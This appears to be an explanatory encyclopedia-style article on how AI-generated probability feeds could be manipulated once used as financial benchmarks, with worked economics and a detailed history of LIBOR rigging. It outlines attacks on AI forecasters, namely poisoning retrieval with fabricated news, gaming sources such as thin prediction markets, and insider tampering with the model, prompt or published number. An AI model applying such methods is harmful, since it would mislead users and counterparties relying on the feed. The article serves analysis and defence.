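# Manipulation of AI Probability Feeds Used as Shared Benchmarks

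## What an AI probability feed is and when it becomes a benchmark

An AI probability feed is a regularly updated series of AI-generated probabilities for future events, which its operator publishes to many users. The events include elections, interest-rate decisions, defaults and wars. Several companies now run such forecasting systems, and since February 2026 one company's numbers have appeared on the Bloomberg Terminal, a data service that much of the financial industry uses.

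Manipulating a feed means moving its published number for reasons other than news about the event. The worry comes from finance, where banks that supplied estimates for LIBOR, an interest rate written into loans and derivatives around the world, skewed those estimates to suit their own trading positions, and currency dealers manipulated the 4 pm exchange-rate fix. An AI feed draws on a lot of outside material rather than a panel of banks, and anyone with a financial stake in the number has a reason to tamper with that material. The bank scandals are documented, but the evidence that outsiders can move an AI forecaster comes mostly from experiments, for example with fabricated news articles, and the large-scale use of AI feeds in contracts is still largely a prospect.

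### From a question to a published number

To forecast whether the US Federal Reserve will cut interest rates next month, someone must first write a question with one checkable answer, such as "Will the Federal Open Market Committee lower the upper limit of its target range for the federal funds rate at its next scheduled meeting?" This wording excludes an emergency cut between meetings and treats quarter-point and half-point cuts alike. Another operator with the same view of the economy might count an emergency cut and so publish a slightly higher probability. In the July 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked a human superforecaster (a person with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) whether the rate of common colds would halve by 2040. She answered 5 to 10 percent, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the wording.

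The system then breaks the question up. The forecaster built by the company Cassi AI generates sub-questions and search queries, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. For the Fed question, these might cover the latest inflation figures, recent speeches by committee members and the prices of interest-rate futures. Next, the system searches for documents and places them in the model's working text, a step called retrieval. Cassi's pipeline filters the results for relevance and recency. When Alexander put his question about colds to the forecaster of the company FutureSearch, it sent out subagents (helper models with their own tasks) and returned an answer of 7 percent after five minutes, for $8. The answer cited 212 sources, more than a person could check in that time.

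Much of what an AI system retrieves about the Fed is other people's forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes a Financial Times test that compared an AI forecaster with the market on past rate decisions. In its rationale for the April 2026 meeting, the AI system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, it had listed two of them, the CME FedWatch Tool and Polymarket, as anchors. FedWatch converts futures prices into probabilities, and Polymarket is a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and has an interest in making this point, but the quoted rationales are the system's own output.

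Once the documents are in place, the operator runs several models, or one model several times, because the same prompt can produce different answers. If five runs give 0.60, 0.66, 0.70, 0.72 and 0.92, the mean is 0.72 and the median is 0.70, so the choice of aggregation rule moves the result by two percentage points. Cassi instead has another model analyze the ensemble's reasoning and produce the final forecast. Some developers also apply a statistical correction for known biases of language models. The operator then timestamps the number, publishes it, and repeats the process later.

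A manipulator can attack this process in three ways. Input poisoning means publishing fabricated material, such as an invented report of a committee member's remarks, so that the AI system uses it as evidence. Source gaming means corrupting a genuine source that the system rightly uses, for example by buying heavily in a thinly traded Polymarket contract to raise its price. Direct tampering means changing the system's model, prompt, calculation or published value, either as an insider or by breaking in. Operators that trade on their own forecasts have a motive to do this.

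### Calibration and the Brier score

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the chance an event will happen. If a feed shows 0.70 for a Fed rate change and the Fed leaves rates alone, the forecast may still have been a good one, so judging a forecaster takes many questions. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, and likewise at every other level. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, summarized in EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), covered about one million resolved questions and contracts. It found that forecasts by people and markets generally matched the observed event rates but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

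Calibration alone is a low bar. If the Fed cuts at a quarter of its meetings, a forecaster who answers 25 percent every time is perfectly calibrated and useless. The Brier score also rewards telling the cases apart. It is the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, so lower is better. Take three meetings with forecasts of a cut at 0.70, 0.20 and 0.90, where only the first meeting brings a cut:

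(0.70 − 1)² = 0.09
(0.20 − 0)² = 0.04
(0.90 − 0)² = 0.81

The average is 0.94 ÷ 3, or about 0.31, and nearly all of it comes from one confident miss. This score is worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always answering 50 percent.

The need to maintain a good track record may not prevent manipulation of a feed, because a large distortion can have little effect on measured accuracy. If the true chance of an event is p and the feed shows q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². When the true chance is 0.70, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.21 and a manipulated forecast of 0.80 has an expected score of 0.22. That ten-point change worsens the expected score by only 0.01, but it is large for somebody whose payment depends on the number. Even an auditor who had the honest forecasts for comparison would need about 340 questions distorted in this way before the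 difference in average score was two standard errors above zero.

### How accurate the forecasters are

ForecastBench, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, is the main ongoing comparison of AI and human forecasters. (AI researchers call a standard test of models a "benchmark", which differs from the financial sense.) Half of its questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from series such as stock prices and economic statistics. The others are "market questions", which come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus.

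In October 2025 human superforecasters were still more accurate than the best AI model. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model, and 0.081 for the superforecasters. By July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters in accuracy. Its tests of the hypothesis that a system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. The institute interpreted these results as parity and did not claim that AI had pulled ahead, though failing to find a difference is weaker than showing that none exists. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions.

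*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives forecasters' scores on ForecastBench's index, where 100 is perfect foresight and 50 is the score for answering 50 percent every time. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialized AI systems 68.8, and ordinary people 62.8, all far below perfect foresight. A forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a probability of 68.9 percent to every event that happened and 31.1 percent to every event that didn't.

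The human and AI scores come from different questions. Thirty-nine superforecasters made their forecasts once, on July 21, 2024, and Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, counted 57 of their market questions that have since resolved. AI systems have answered up to 3,076 other market questions. The institute adjusts for difficulty but acknowledges that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and it has announced a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. Good Judgment points out that superforecasters normally work in teams and keep updating their forecasts, while those in the 2024 exercise worked largely alone. The parity finding therefore applies to individuals who forecast once, who are weaker opponents than a superforecasting team.

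Dominus raised a problem that bears more directly on feeds. ForecastBench shows its forecasters the market price of each market question, taken ten days before the forecast is due. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than that price, and none beat it once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 on the index without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have earned about 70.9. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to demonstrably beating the price, scoring roughly five or six points more than copying would have earned. Dominus warns that a forecast close to the price was not necessarily copied from it. Still, most systems get much of their measured skill on these questions from the market price, so any distortion in that price would carry over into their forecasts.

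A second body of evidence comes from the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament run by the forecasting website Metaculus. In the Spring 2026 edition, humans took the top two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September that an AI had since won a seasonal Cup for the first time. Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026), an article credited to an AI agent, says the London company Mantic won the summer edition, in a field of 676 with about 60 events to forecast. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) likened Cup results to exhibition matches, even though he works with Preseen and had reason to promote them. The Fall 2026 Cup runs until January 1, 2027, according to Metaculus (2026).

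Metaculus also runs a stricter contest in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin well within chance (p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. But professionals took the top four places on the individual leaderboard, and a team of all 274 bots lost by 12.08 points, so a user who picks a feed at random should not expect it to match the professionals.

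There is also less evidence that AI systems forecast well on less common kinds of questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), experts judged AI systems still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the odds of a market crash. But on simple questions about the next few months, the best systems are about as good as the best individual people and far cheaper, which is enough reason for institutions to start using their probabilities.

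### What turns a forecast into a benchmark

A benchmark is a published number that contracts, rules or many separate decisions refer to. A number becomes a benchmark when people who have made no agreement with one another all tie something to it, whether or not it is accurate. An inaccurate benchmark can stay in use for decades.

The most direct way for a feed to become a benchmark is through a contract in which two parties agree that a payment will depend on a number neither of them controls, as some contracts already do with a consumer price index. For example, an insurer might sell a shipping company a policy that pays out if an AI feed's published probability of war in some strait exceeds 40 percent. The policy would pay based on the forecast on the day of the reading, whether or not war followed, so a manipulator would need to keep the number up only until then. A Polymarket contract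 instead settles on the event itself, so a trader who bought at an inflated price loses money when the truth comes out.

Software can create a second kind of tie, which needs no contract and hardly any human decision. *TS Imagine Adds Prediction Market Probabilities to Institutional Risk Platform* (Chmiel, 2026) describes a product that already does this. TS Imagine sells risk software to financial institutions, and its clients can now link event probabilities to their portfolios, so that stress tests and estimates of possible losses update automatically when a probability changes. These probabilities come from prediction markets, not AI forecasts, but an AI feed could be used in the same way. The company did not name the markets or explain how it handles thinly traded ones, which are the cheapest to move.

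A number can also become a reference because others cite it. Alexander argued that an AI forecaster has an advantage over a human expert in this respect because it is a standardized, branded product that anyone can consult and quote. Bright Line Watch, an academic project that monitors the state of American democracy, already publishes the probabilities of Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch beside those of experts and of the Metaculus community. This is still far from a financial benchmark, which has a fixing, a calculation at a set time that turns inputs into the published value, and an administrator, the body that controls that process. In Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), Mantic's forecasts date from June 16, Preseen's from July 8 and 21, and FutureSearch's from between July 7 and 27, so they share no set time.

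The closest thing to a market-wide feed comes from Vico Technologies, a New York company. Vico (2026) announced in February that its AI forecasts of political, geopolitical and economic events were available on the Bloomberg Terminal alongside prices from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. In its press release, Vico calls prediction markets vulnerable to manipulation and insider trading and presents its forecasts as more accurate, but it gives no accuracy scores. It also doesn't list the system's inputs, so readers cannot tell whether the forecasts use the market prices displayed next to them. If they do, a distorted market price would also distort the forecast, which would then seem to confirm the price.

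Vico's announcement mentions investors who use its forecasts to test views and size risk, and officials who use them to set alerts. Neither the announcement nor Chmiel's report gives an example of a contract, fund or rule that settles on an AI-generated probability. A private one could exist, since two parties can write any published number into a swap. But a company launching a feed would have had good reason to advertise a fund that tracked it. For now, people who rely on AI feeds mostly read them and decide for themselves, so a manipulator has to move the number and also hope that readers act on it.

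## Who gains from moving the number

A manipulator weighs what a shift in the published number earns against the cost of producing the shift and the expected punishment. Let X be the manipulator's exposure, the money it gains for each unit that the benchmark moves, and let d be the size of the shift. For a probability, one unit is the whole scale from 0 to 1. If the shift costs c(d) to produce, and the authorities catch the manipulator with probability r and impose a penalty F, then

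expected profit = X·d − c(d) − r·F

Suppose a bank holds a contract that pays $1 million times a feed's published probability that some company will default. Raising the published figure from 0.10 to 0.30 would earn the bank an extra $200,000.

Large shifts usually cost disproportionately more than small ones. In a market, a buyer who wants to raise the price by d must buy roughly k·d contracts, where k is a constant that reflects how hard the price is to move, and pays on average d/2 above the starting price for each. If the starting price was right, the buyer's expected loss is

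c(d) = k·d²/2

With no penalty, pushing slightly further earns X and costs k·d per unit of shift. The manipulator keeps pushing until the two are equal, at a shift of d = X/k, for a profit of X²/(2k). If k is $5 million, the bank's best shift is 0.20, which costs $100,000 and leaves a profit of $100,000. A bank with twice the exposure would push the number twice as far and make four times as much.

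A fixed penalty affects whether manipulation is worth attempting, but not the size of the most profitable shift. A 10 percent chance of a $1 million fine eliminates the smaller bank's expected profit, but the larger bank still expects to make $300,000. A fine that deters manipulation while a benchmark is little used may therefore stop working as more money comes to depend on the benchmark.

*Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) gives a rough estimate of the cost of moving a prediction market price. A median of $21,773 in net buying or selling accompanied a five-point move. A manipulator would lose much less than that. At a price near 50 cents, $21,773 buys about 43,500 contracts, and overpaying by an average of 2.5 cents on each costs about $1,100. The rest of the money is held in contracts that the trader can sell later. If a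 benchmark copied that market price, the bank with $1 million of exposure would gain $50,000 from the same move. But the estimate comes from ordinary trading and covers only the 43 percent of contracts in which an effect was detectable, and a trader who had to hold the price against determined opponents would pay more.

The cost of moving an AI feed may depend little on how far it moves, because a fabricated article costs about the same to write whether it shifts the forecast by two points or by twenty. If so, only a manipulator's fear of detection limits the size of the shift.

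### The interested parties

**Holders of linked contracts** may want the number higher or lower at the moment it sets their payout. Derivatives desks at the LIBOR banks were in this position. A more recent case is Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract, which pays $1 if Bitcoin ends a five-minute window at or above its starting price. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) found that after the contract's launch in February 2026, net order flow in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50 percent on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, and the resulting price moves partly reversed within seconds. In the tenth of windows with the most unusual late trading, when that trading ran against a side the market had given at least a 90 percent chance, that side lost 34 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent in normal windows. They attribute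 $8.2 million of winnings over two months to 821 wallets, mostly at the expense of retail traders.

In August 2026, Polymarket made the price harder to move by settling the contract on an average price, which it soon lengthened to cover the final 60 seconds. A ten-second push now shifts the result by only a sixth as much. To get the same effect as before, a manipulator must move Bitcoin six times as far, which costs 36 times as much under the quadratic cost above. The late trading largely disappeared. Wallets that the researchers' rule flagged as manipulators made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in the 79 days after. Some of that fall would have happened anyway because the rule picks out wallets by their winnings, but the drop in late trading does not depend on the rule.

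Contract holders may also pressure a source. In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for the Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had struck open ground outside Jerusalem. According to Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026), bettors had wagered more than $14 million on a Polymarket question that excluded intercepted missiles, so many of them stood to lose money because of his report. Some pressed him to change it, and one offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading him. Another, who wrote of losing $900,000, threatened to spend at least that much to ruin him. These bettors wanted to change how the question resolved, but AI forecasters also retrieve reports like Fabian's, so altering one could change a forecast too.

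**The people and organizations being forecast** can gain from a favorable number. A candidate wants to look electable, a company wants its default to look unlikely, and a government may want investors to see little risk of a coup. Giberson's *More on Prediction Market Manipulation* describes how the website of James Miceli, a congressional candidate, urged supporters to buy shares in him on a play-money prediction market. Sometimes the person being forecast also has money at stake. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) gives the hypothetical example of an actor whose salary depends on a market's forecast of box-office sales.

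Traders who want to profit from a contract and borrowers who want to look sound call for different safeguards. A trader needs the distortion only at the fixing, and its direction depends on the trader's position. A weak borrower wants the number low every day, as did the banks that reported low borrowing costs to LIBOR to appear healthy. Barring a feed's staff and sources from holding contracts linked to it would remove the trader's motive but not the borrower's. Averaging over an hour would also be less effective against a borrower who is prepared to push the number down all year.

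**Operators** can have both motives. An operator, or an employee, might hold a position that gains when the feed moves. An operator that sells forecasts also wants a good record and few embarrassing jumps, which gives it a reason to nudge its output toward the market consensus even when its system produces a different forecast. This favors no particular outcome, but it deprives users of the independent forecast they are paying for. An operator can change its own number while spending almost nothing, so k is close to zero and the best shift X/k is very large. Only the risk of detection and punishment restrains the operator.

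**Political campaigns** want headlines. They usually hold no contract, so X in the formula stands for whatever a campaign would pay for each unit of movement. Campaigns were trying to move election odds before scientific polling existed. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) describes the election betting that flourished in New York between 1880 and 1944, with party operatives openly taking part. Tammany Hall, the city's Democratic machine, reputedly kept a special fund for its wagers. In 1916 Democrats accused their opponents of sending money to Wall Street to worsen Woodrow Wilson's odds and so sway upstate farmers.

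A modern episode shows how cheap such publicity can be. On October 15, 2004, a single trader's sales on the TradeSports exchange drove the price of George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 within minutes. The price recovered in less than an hour, but papers including the Wall Street Journal covered the episode. Rhode and Strumpf put the trader's investment at $20,000, while a full-page advertisement in the Journal would have cost $200,000.

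Ibrahim and Zaki estimated what it would cost today to move a market's odds and reliably get the press to cite them. They examined 44,976 cases from 2024 and 2025 in which concentrated trading accompanied a Polymarket price move of at least five points. In the least prominent fifth of markets, such a move typically took $5,171, and the press cited the market's odds within a week 0.55 percent of the time. In the most prominent fifth, it took $56,927, and the press cited the odds 6.93 percent of the time. Dividing cost by citation rate gives $0.7 million to $1.0 million per cited move at every level of prominence. A campaign, an industry group or a government could afford that, and the true cost is lower because traders can resell their positions. The estimate depends on manufactured moves attracting as much coverage as ordinary ones, many of which probably reflected real news.

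### When the forecast changes the event

A published probability can also change the chance of the event it forecasts. Suppose lenders charge the company more interest as the published probability of default, q, rises. Suppose also that the extra interest makes default more likely, so that its true chance is 0.05 + 0.5q. An accurate feed shows 0.10, because 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10. If the bank pushes the feed to 0.30, the true chance rises to 0.20.

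Researchers call this influence of a forecast on its own target performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that authoritative economic forecasts would change the activity they described and so turn out wrong. Later economists answered that there is a forecast that will still come true after people react to it, provided the outcome doesn't jump suddenly as the forecast changes. In the example, that forecast is 0.10.

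The bank can profit from the feedback on top of the $200,000 it collects on the linked contract. If it also holds insurance against the company's default, that insurance gains value because default has become twice as likely. *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices* (Goldstein and Guembel, 2008) analyzes a similar scheme in the stock market. A trader with no information sells a company's shares short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. Managers read the falling price as bad news and invest less than they should, which lowers the company's real value and lets the trader buy back at a profit. Only selling is profitable in the model, because a trader who distorts investment by buying ends up owning shares in the company it has damaged.

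Feedback also hides the manipulation. When an auditor compares the default forecasts with what happened, the feed looks 10 points too high, although the bank raised it by 20. The distortion adds (0.30 − 0.20)² = 0.01 to the expected Brier score, compared with 0.04 if lenders had ignored the feed. A stronger reaction from lenders can erase the evidence. If they refuse to refinance any company whose published probability exceeds 25 percent, and the company fails as a result, the false forecast of 30 percent will look like an early warning.

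Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can always find predictions that influence outcomes and still match them on average. An observer who sees only the data would conclude, "It's just a great predictor." When many people act on a feed, a good calibration record is therefore weak evidence that the feed is honest.

Other forecasts become wrong because people act on them. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example in which officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50 percent, and distancing always works. A forecast of 80 percent leads to distancing and few cases, while a forecast of 20 percent leads to no distancing and many cases, so every forecast is wrong. A dishonest operator can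 use this effect as an excuse when it publishes an invented 80 percent chance of war and no war follows, by saying that its warning prevented one.

Operators may also want to steer events for their own benefit. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, distinguishes predicting accurately from pushing people toward a chosen outcome, and discusses "performative power", a firm's ability to push people in this way. An AI feed would have this power only if people changed their behavior in response to it, and there is little evidence that they do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested whether language models' errors had spread into the community forecasts on Metaculus. Those forecasts had drifted in the direction of the models' predictions, with a correlation of 0.20, but the link disappeared after the researchers accounted for both sets of predictions moving toward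 the truth. Metaculus forecasters are experienced and were more accurate than the models tested, so they had little reason to defer to them. Lenders without forecasting expertise might behave differently.

### Do manipulators attract their own correction?

Some economists argue that would-be manipulators are good for a market. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance and a manipulator has pushed its contract to 80 cents. Anyone who knows the true chance can sell at that price and make 10 cents per contract on average, in effect at the manipulator's expense. The prospect of that profit gives more people a reason to study the question.

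*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a market in which one trader wants to move the price. The other traders do not know exactly what price the manipulator wants, but they know the average target and allow for it, so the average has no effect on the price. The unpredictable part of the manipulation works like random trading, which makes it more profitable to be informed. Greater uncertainty about the manipulator's aim can therefore make prices more accurate on average. Hanson added in a blog post, *Rah Price Manipulators* (Overcoming Bias), that a particular manipulator can still move the price on a particular day if others suspect that the trades reflect real information. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004), also assumes risk-neutral traders, who care only about their average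 gain. Real traders with limited funds may stop before they have corrected the price.

Much of the older evidence supports the argument. In the 2000 presidential election, Rhode and Strumpf made random investments on the Iowa Electronic Market, a small academic exchange, amounting to about 2 percent of its trading volume. Prices jumped, then typically returned to their earlier level within a few hours, compared with days in the historical New York market. In a laboratory experiment described in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues gave some traders a bonus that depended on what observers predicted after watching the market. Those traders tried to distort prices, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate.

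Deck and colleagues made the manipulators stronger. Eight ordinary traders each received a hint, correct two times in three, about whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. A manipulator who knew the answer held a third of the money in the market and was rewarded only for misleading the people who used its prices to make forecasts. Without manipulators, the correlation between the average price and the best estimate from all the hints was 0.69 in one group and 0.59 in another. With manipulators, it was 0.02, and inexperienced forecasters did worse than chance. The manipulators also made money on their trades in almost 70 percent of the periods in which they were active, so trading losses did not deter them. The experiment was small and deliberately favored the manipulators, so it shows that traders can fail to correct a manipulated price, but not how often they do.

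Real markets with large traders may resemble Deck's laboratory markets more than the Iowa exchange. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), a simulation study, notes that much of the evidence for accurate prices comes from markets with strict limits on individual positions. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), a field experiment on 817 markets, Rasooly and Rozzi also moved prices, and the changes did not quickly reverse.

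Even a fast correction may come too late. Bitcoin's price began to recover within ten seconds of the pushes that Dai and colleagues studied, but the contract had already settled. A benchmark based on the TradeSports price at the bottom of the 2004 sell-off would have recorded 10 percent for a candidate whom traders had put at 54 percent minutes earlier. Hanson and Oprea's result is about average accuracy, but the holder of a linked contract needs only one wrong reading to profit.

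Feedback can also discourage the traders who would correct an inflated price. In *Feedback Effects and the Limits to Arbitrage*, Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang (2014) point out that selling a company's shares on bad news alerts its managers, who may then fix the problem. Fixing it raises the company's value and cuts into the seller's profit, so some investors hold back and bad news reaches the price slowly.

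Markets correct manipulated prices best when well-funded traders know that manipulation is possible, can take large positions against it, and have time to act before anyone reads the price. The contract's payout must also depend on an event that the price does not cause. An AI feed lacks this means of correction because nobody can trade against it. If the feed shows 0.80 for an event with a true chance of 0.70, a trader who knows this has no one to bet against unless somebody else offers to trade at the feed's number. Trading a contract that settles on the feed does not correct the error either. If the contract pays $1 times the feed's number, a trader who expects the feed still to show 0.80 at the fixing will pay up to 80 cents for it, whatever the true chance, so the contract's price reproduces the error.

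If a manipulated feed's users trade on its error and move a prediction market's price, other traders can profit by trading against the error, and the feed will pick up part of the correction if it uses that price as an input. An administrator could also pay a reward to anyone who exposes a fabricated source before the fixing.

People who lose on linked contracts also have a motive to intervene, but it weakens as more people share the loss. Suppose a thousand investors, each with $1,000 of exposure, are on the other side of the bank's contract. When the bank raises the number by 0.20, they lose $200,000 together but only $200 each, which is too little to pay for an investigation. Pushing the number back down would earn each of them at most ten cents, if k is again $5 million. A single investor holding the whole opposite side would have as much reason to oppose the bank as the bank had to move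 the number.

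## How banks moved LIBOR

As with an AI feed, nobody could correct LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, by trading against it. Its value each day came from banks' estimates of their own borrowing costs, and a trader who thought it was wrong could only bet on what the banks would report next. Tiny shifts in the rate moved large sums because, at its peak, contracts worth well over $300 trillion referred to it. These included loans, mortgages and interest rate swaps, in which one party pays a fixed rate and the other a rate that changes with the market. The way banks shifted LIBOR is unusually well documented because investigators obtained the traders' own messages.

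### The calculation

The UK Supreme Court's *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025) describes how LIBOR worked between 2006 and 2010. The British Bankers' Association, a trade body for banks operating in London, administered it and chose a panel of 16 banks for each of the dollar, sterling and the yen. Between 11:00 and 11:10 each working day, every panel bank submitted the rate at which it could borrow from other banks just before 11:00, with a separate figure for each length of loan. The data company Thomson Reuters ranked the 16 figures, discarded the highest four and the lowest four, and averaged the remaining eight to produce a trimmed mean.

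Suppose sixteen banks submit rates from 5.00 to 5.15 percent in steps of 0.01. The fixing is the average of the middle eight, 5.04 to 5.11, which is 5.075 percent. If the bank that should report 5.04 reports 5.20 instead, Thomson Reuters discards the 5.20 as one of the four highest figures. But 5.12 is then no longer among the four highest, so it replaces 5.04 in the average, and the fixing rises to 5.085 percent.

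| Submissions | Lowest four (discarded) | Middle eight (averaged) | Highest four (discarded) | Fixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 5.00–5.03 | 5.04–5.11 | 5.12–5.15 | 5.075 |
| Bank at 5.04 reports 5.20 | 5.00–5.03 | 5.05–5.12 | 5.13–5.15, 5.20 | 5.085 |
| Banks at 5.04 and 5.05 both report 5.20 | 5.00–5.03 | 5.06–5.13 | 5.14, 5.15, 5.20, 5.20 | 5.095 |

The one false figure has moved the fixing by 0.01 percentage points, which traders call a basis point. On $50 billion of three-month contracts that is worth

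$50 billion × 0.0001 × ¼ = $1.25 million

A second bank doubles the gain.

Trimming limits how far one false report can move the fixing. If the bank had reported 9 percent, the fixing would still have been 5.085, while a simple average of all 16 figures would have risen by about a quarter of a percentage point. But the bank could have gained the same one basis point by reporting 5.12, which is inside the range of the honest answers and would have surprised nobody. That report would have raised a simple average by only half a basis point. Trimming therefore protects a benchmark against extreme figures but can make it more sensitive to plausible ones.

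The gain also depends on how far apart the banks' submissions are. In November 2005 Matthew Connolly, who supervised derivatives traders at Deutsche Bank in New York, told the bank's dollar submitter in London that his desk would prefer a higher one-month rate because it was due to receive payments on about $15 billion. The submitter had expected to report 4.29 percent and reported 4.295. The other seven submissions in the middle eight were all 4.29, so the published rate was 4.29063 instead of 4.29. The difference, a sixteenth of a basis point, was worth roughly $7,800 on one month's interest. A single request like this earned little, which helps explain why traders asked so often.

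### Requests from the trading desks

On June 27, 2012, the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, fined Barclays £59.5 million. The regulator's *Final Notice* (2012) to the bank describes traders who knew each day how much they stood to gain or lose from a one-basis-point move. On Friday, March 10, 2006, one of them asked for a very low three-month dollar submission the following Monday, when contracts on about $80 billion would reset. His exposure was about $2 million per basis point. That Monday, the submitter told a colleague on the same desk that he was going for 90 "altho 91 is what I should be posting", meaning 4.90 percent instead of 4.91. LIBOR was an average of eight submissions, so a one-basis-point change by one bank could move it by at most an eighth of a basis point, worth no more than about $250,000 to the trader.

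The trader had also written that he would like Barclays to get "kicked out" of the average. He understood the arithmetic shown in the table, where a figure excluded from the average can still cause another bank's figure to be included.

The authority found that between January 2005 and June 2009 at least 14 Barclays traders made at least 173 requests for dollar LIBOR submissions, 58 for Euribor (the equivalent rate for the euro) and 26 for yen LIBOR. It counted an email that asked for a high three-month figure and a low six-month figure as two requests. It compared 111 of the dollar requests with what Barclays submitted. About 70 percent of the submissions were consistent with the request, 14 percent were not, and the rest were unclear. For the 42 Euribor requests it compared, 86 percent of the submissions were consistent.

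Those percentages overstate how often a request changed the figure. The authority checked whether the submission, and its rank on the panel, had moved in the requested direction since the day before, and some submissions would have done so without any request. The submitters' statements are better evidence. One told investigators that he had moved his figures by one or two basis points to oblige the traders. He also said that Barclays could still have borrowed at the rates he submitted, and a US court later overturned convictions on a similar argument. Another submitter denied taking requests into account.

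Traders also worked across banks. Barclays' traders made at least 63 requests to outside traders, 56 of them about Euribor. The Euribor panel had at least 40 banks, and the calculation discarded the highest and lowest 15 percent of submissions. With 40 banks, that leaves 28 submissions in the average, so one bank that shades its submission by a basis point moves the result by at most 1/28 of a basis point. Because a single bank had less influence on a larger panel, traders had more reason to coordinate with other banks.

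One Barclays trader spent months arranging an alliance with traders at several other panel banks for March 19, 2007, when many futures contracts took their settlement price from three-month Euribor. He built a position that would profit from a low rate, asked the other traders for low submissions, and talked of using Barclays' treasury to push down money market rates. Afterwards he told one ally that "the trick is you must not do this alone". The same day, a hedge fund trader complained to him that Barclays' low submission was drawing attention. The plan combined false submissions with source gaming, since market rates that Barclays had pushed down would mislead even honest submitters at other banks.

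Traders could also manipulate yen LIBOR through brokers, who arrange loans between banks. Submitters relied on brokers for information about the market. Some brokers earned large commissions from particular derivatives traders, and the UK Supreme Court noted that some were willing to help those traders influence the published rate. According to the law firm Orrick's *UBS Fined £160 Million for Significant Failings in Relation to LIBOR*, the regulator found that UBS had colluded with brokers to manipulate other banks' yen submissions. A trader at one bank could therefore influence the estimates of honest submitters at several others.

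UBS paid far more than Barclays. The Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2012) to UBS, dated December 19, imposed a £160 million fine for misconduct between 2005 and 2010 and documented at least 2,000 requests. TradeArabia's *How UBS manipulated interest rates* (2012) reported that US authorities took $1.2 billion and the Swiss regulator 59 million francs. In February 2013 the British authority fined the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) £87.5 million after documenting at least 219 requests. These counts are minimums, because spoken requests usually left no trace.

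The Barclays notice does not estimate how much the bank earned from the requests or how far they moved the published rates. The authority found that the requests had created a risk of manipulation, which was all its rules required. It established the traders' exposure in the profit formula and their attempts to shift the rate, but not the size of the shift.

### Low submissions to look healthy

The second motive was to avoid looking like a risky borrower. Each bank's submission appeared next to its name every day, so a high figure was a public sign that other banks thought the bank was risky. Looking risky became dangerous when lending between banks dried up in the second half of 2007. On September 3, Bloomberg reported that Barclays' submissions in three currencies were the highest on the panel and asked what was going wrong at the bank. Senior managers complained about the publicity, and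 lower-level managers then told the submitters to reduce their figures, a practice bankers called lowballing.

On November 29, 2007, a Barclays submitter intended to report 5.50 percent for one-month dollar LIBOR, when offers in the market were at 5.60. Colleagues on a conference call overruled him because 5.50 would have been 20 basis points above the next-highest bank's rate, and Barclays reported 5.30. Five days later, he or another submitter wrote to a manager that Barclays and the rest of the panel were contributing "patently false rates". Barclays' compliance department then told the regulator that it was concerned about other banks' low rates, but did not mention that managers were overruling Barclays' own submitter.

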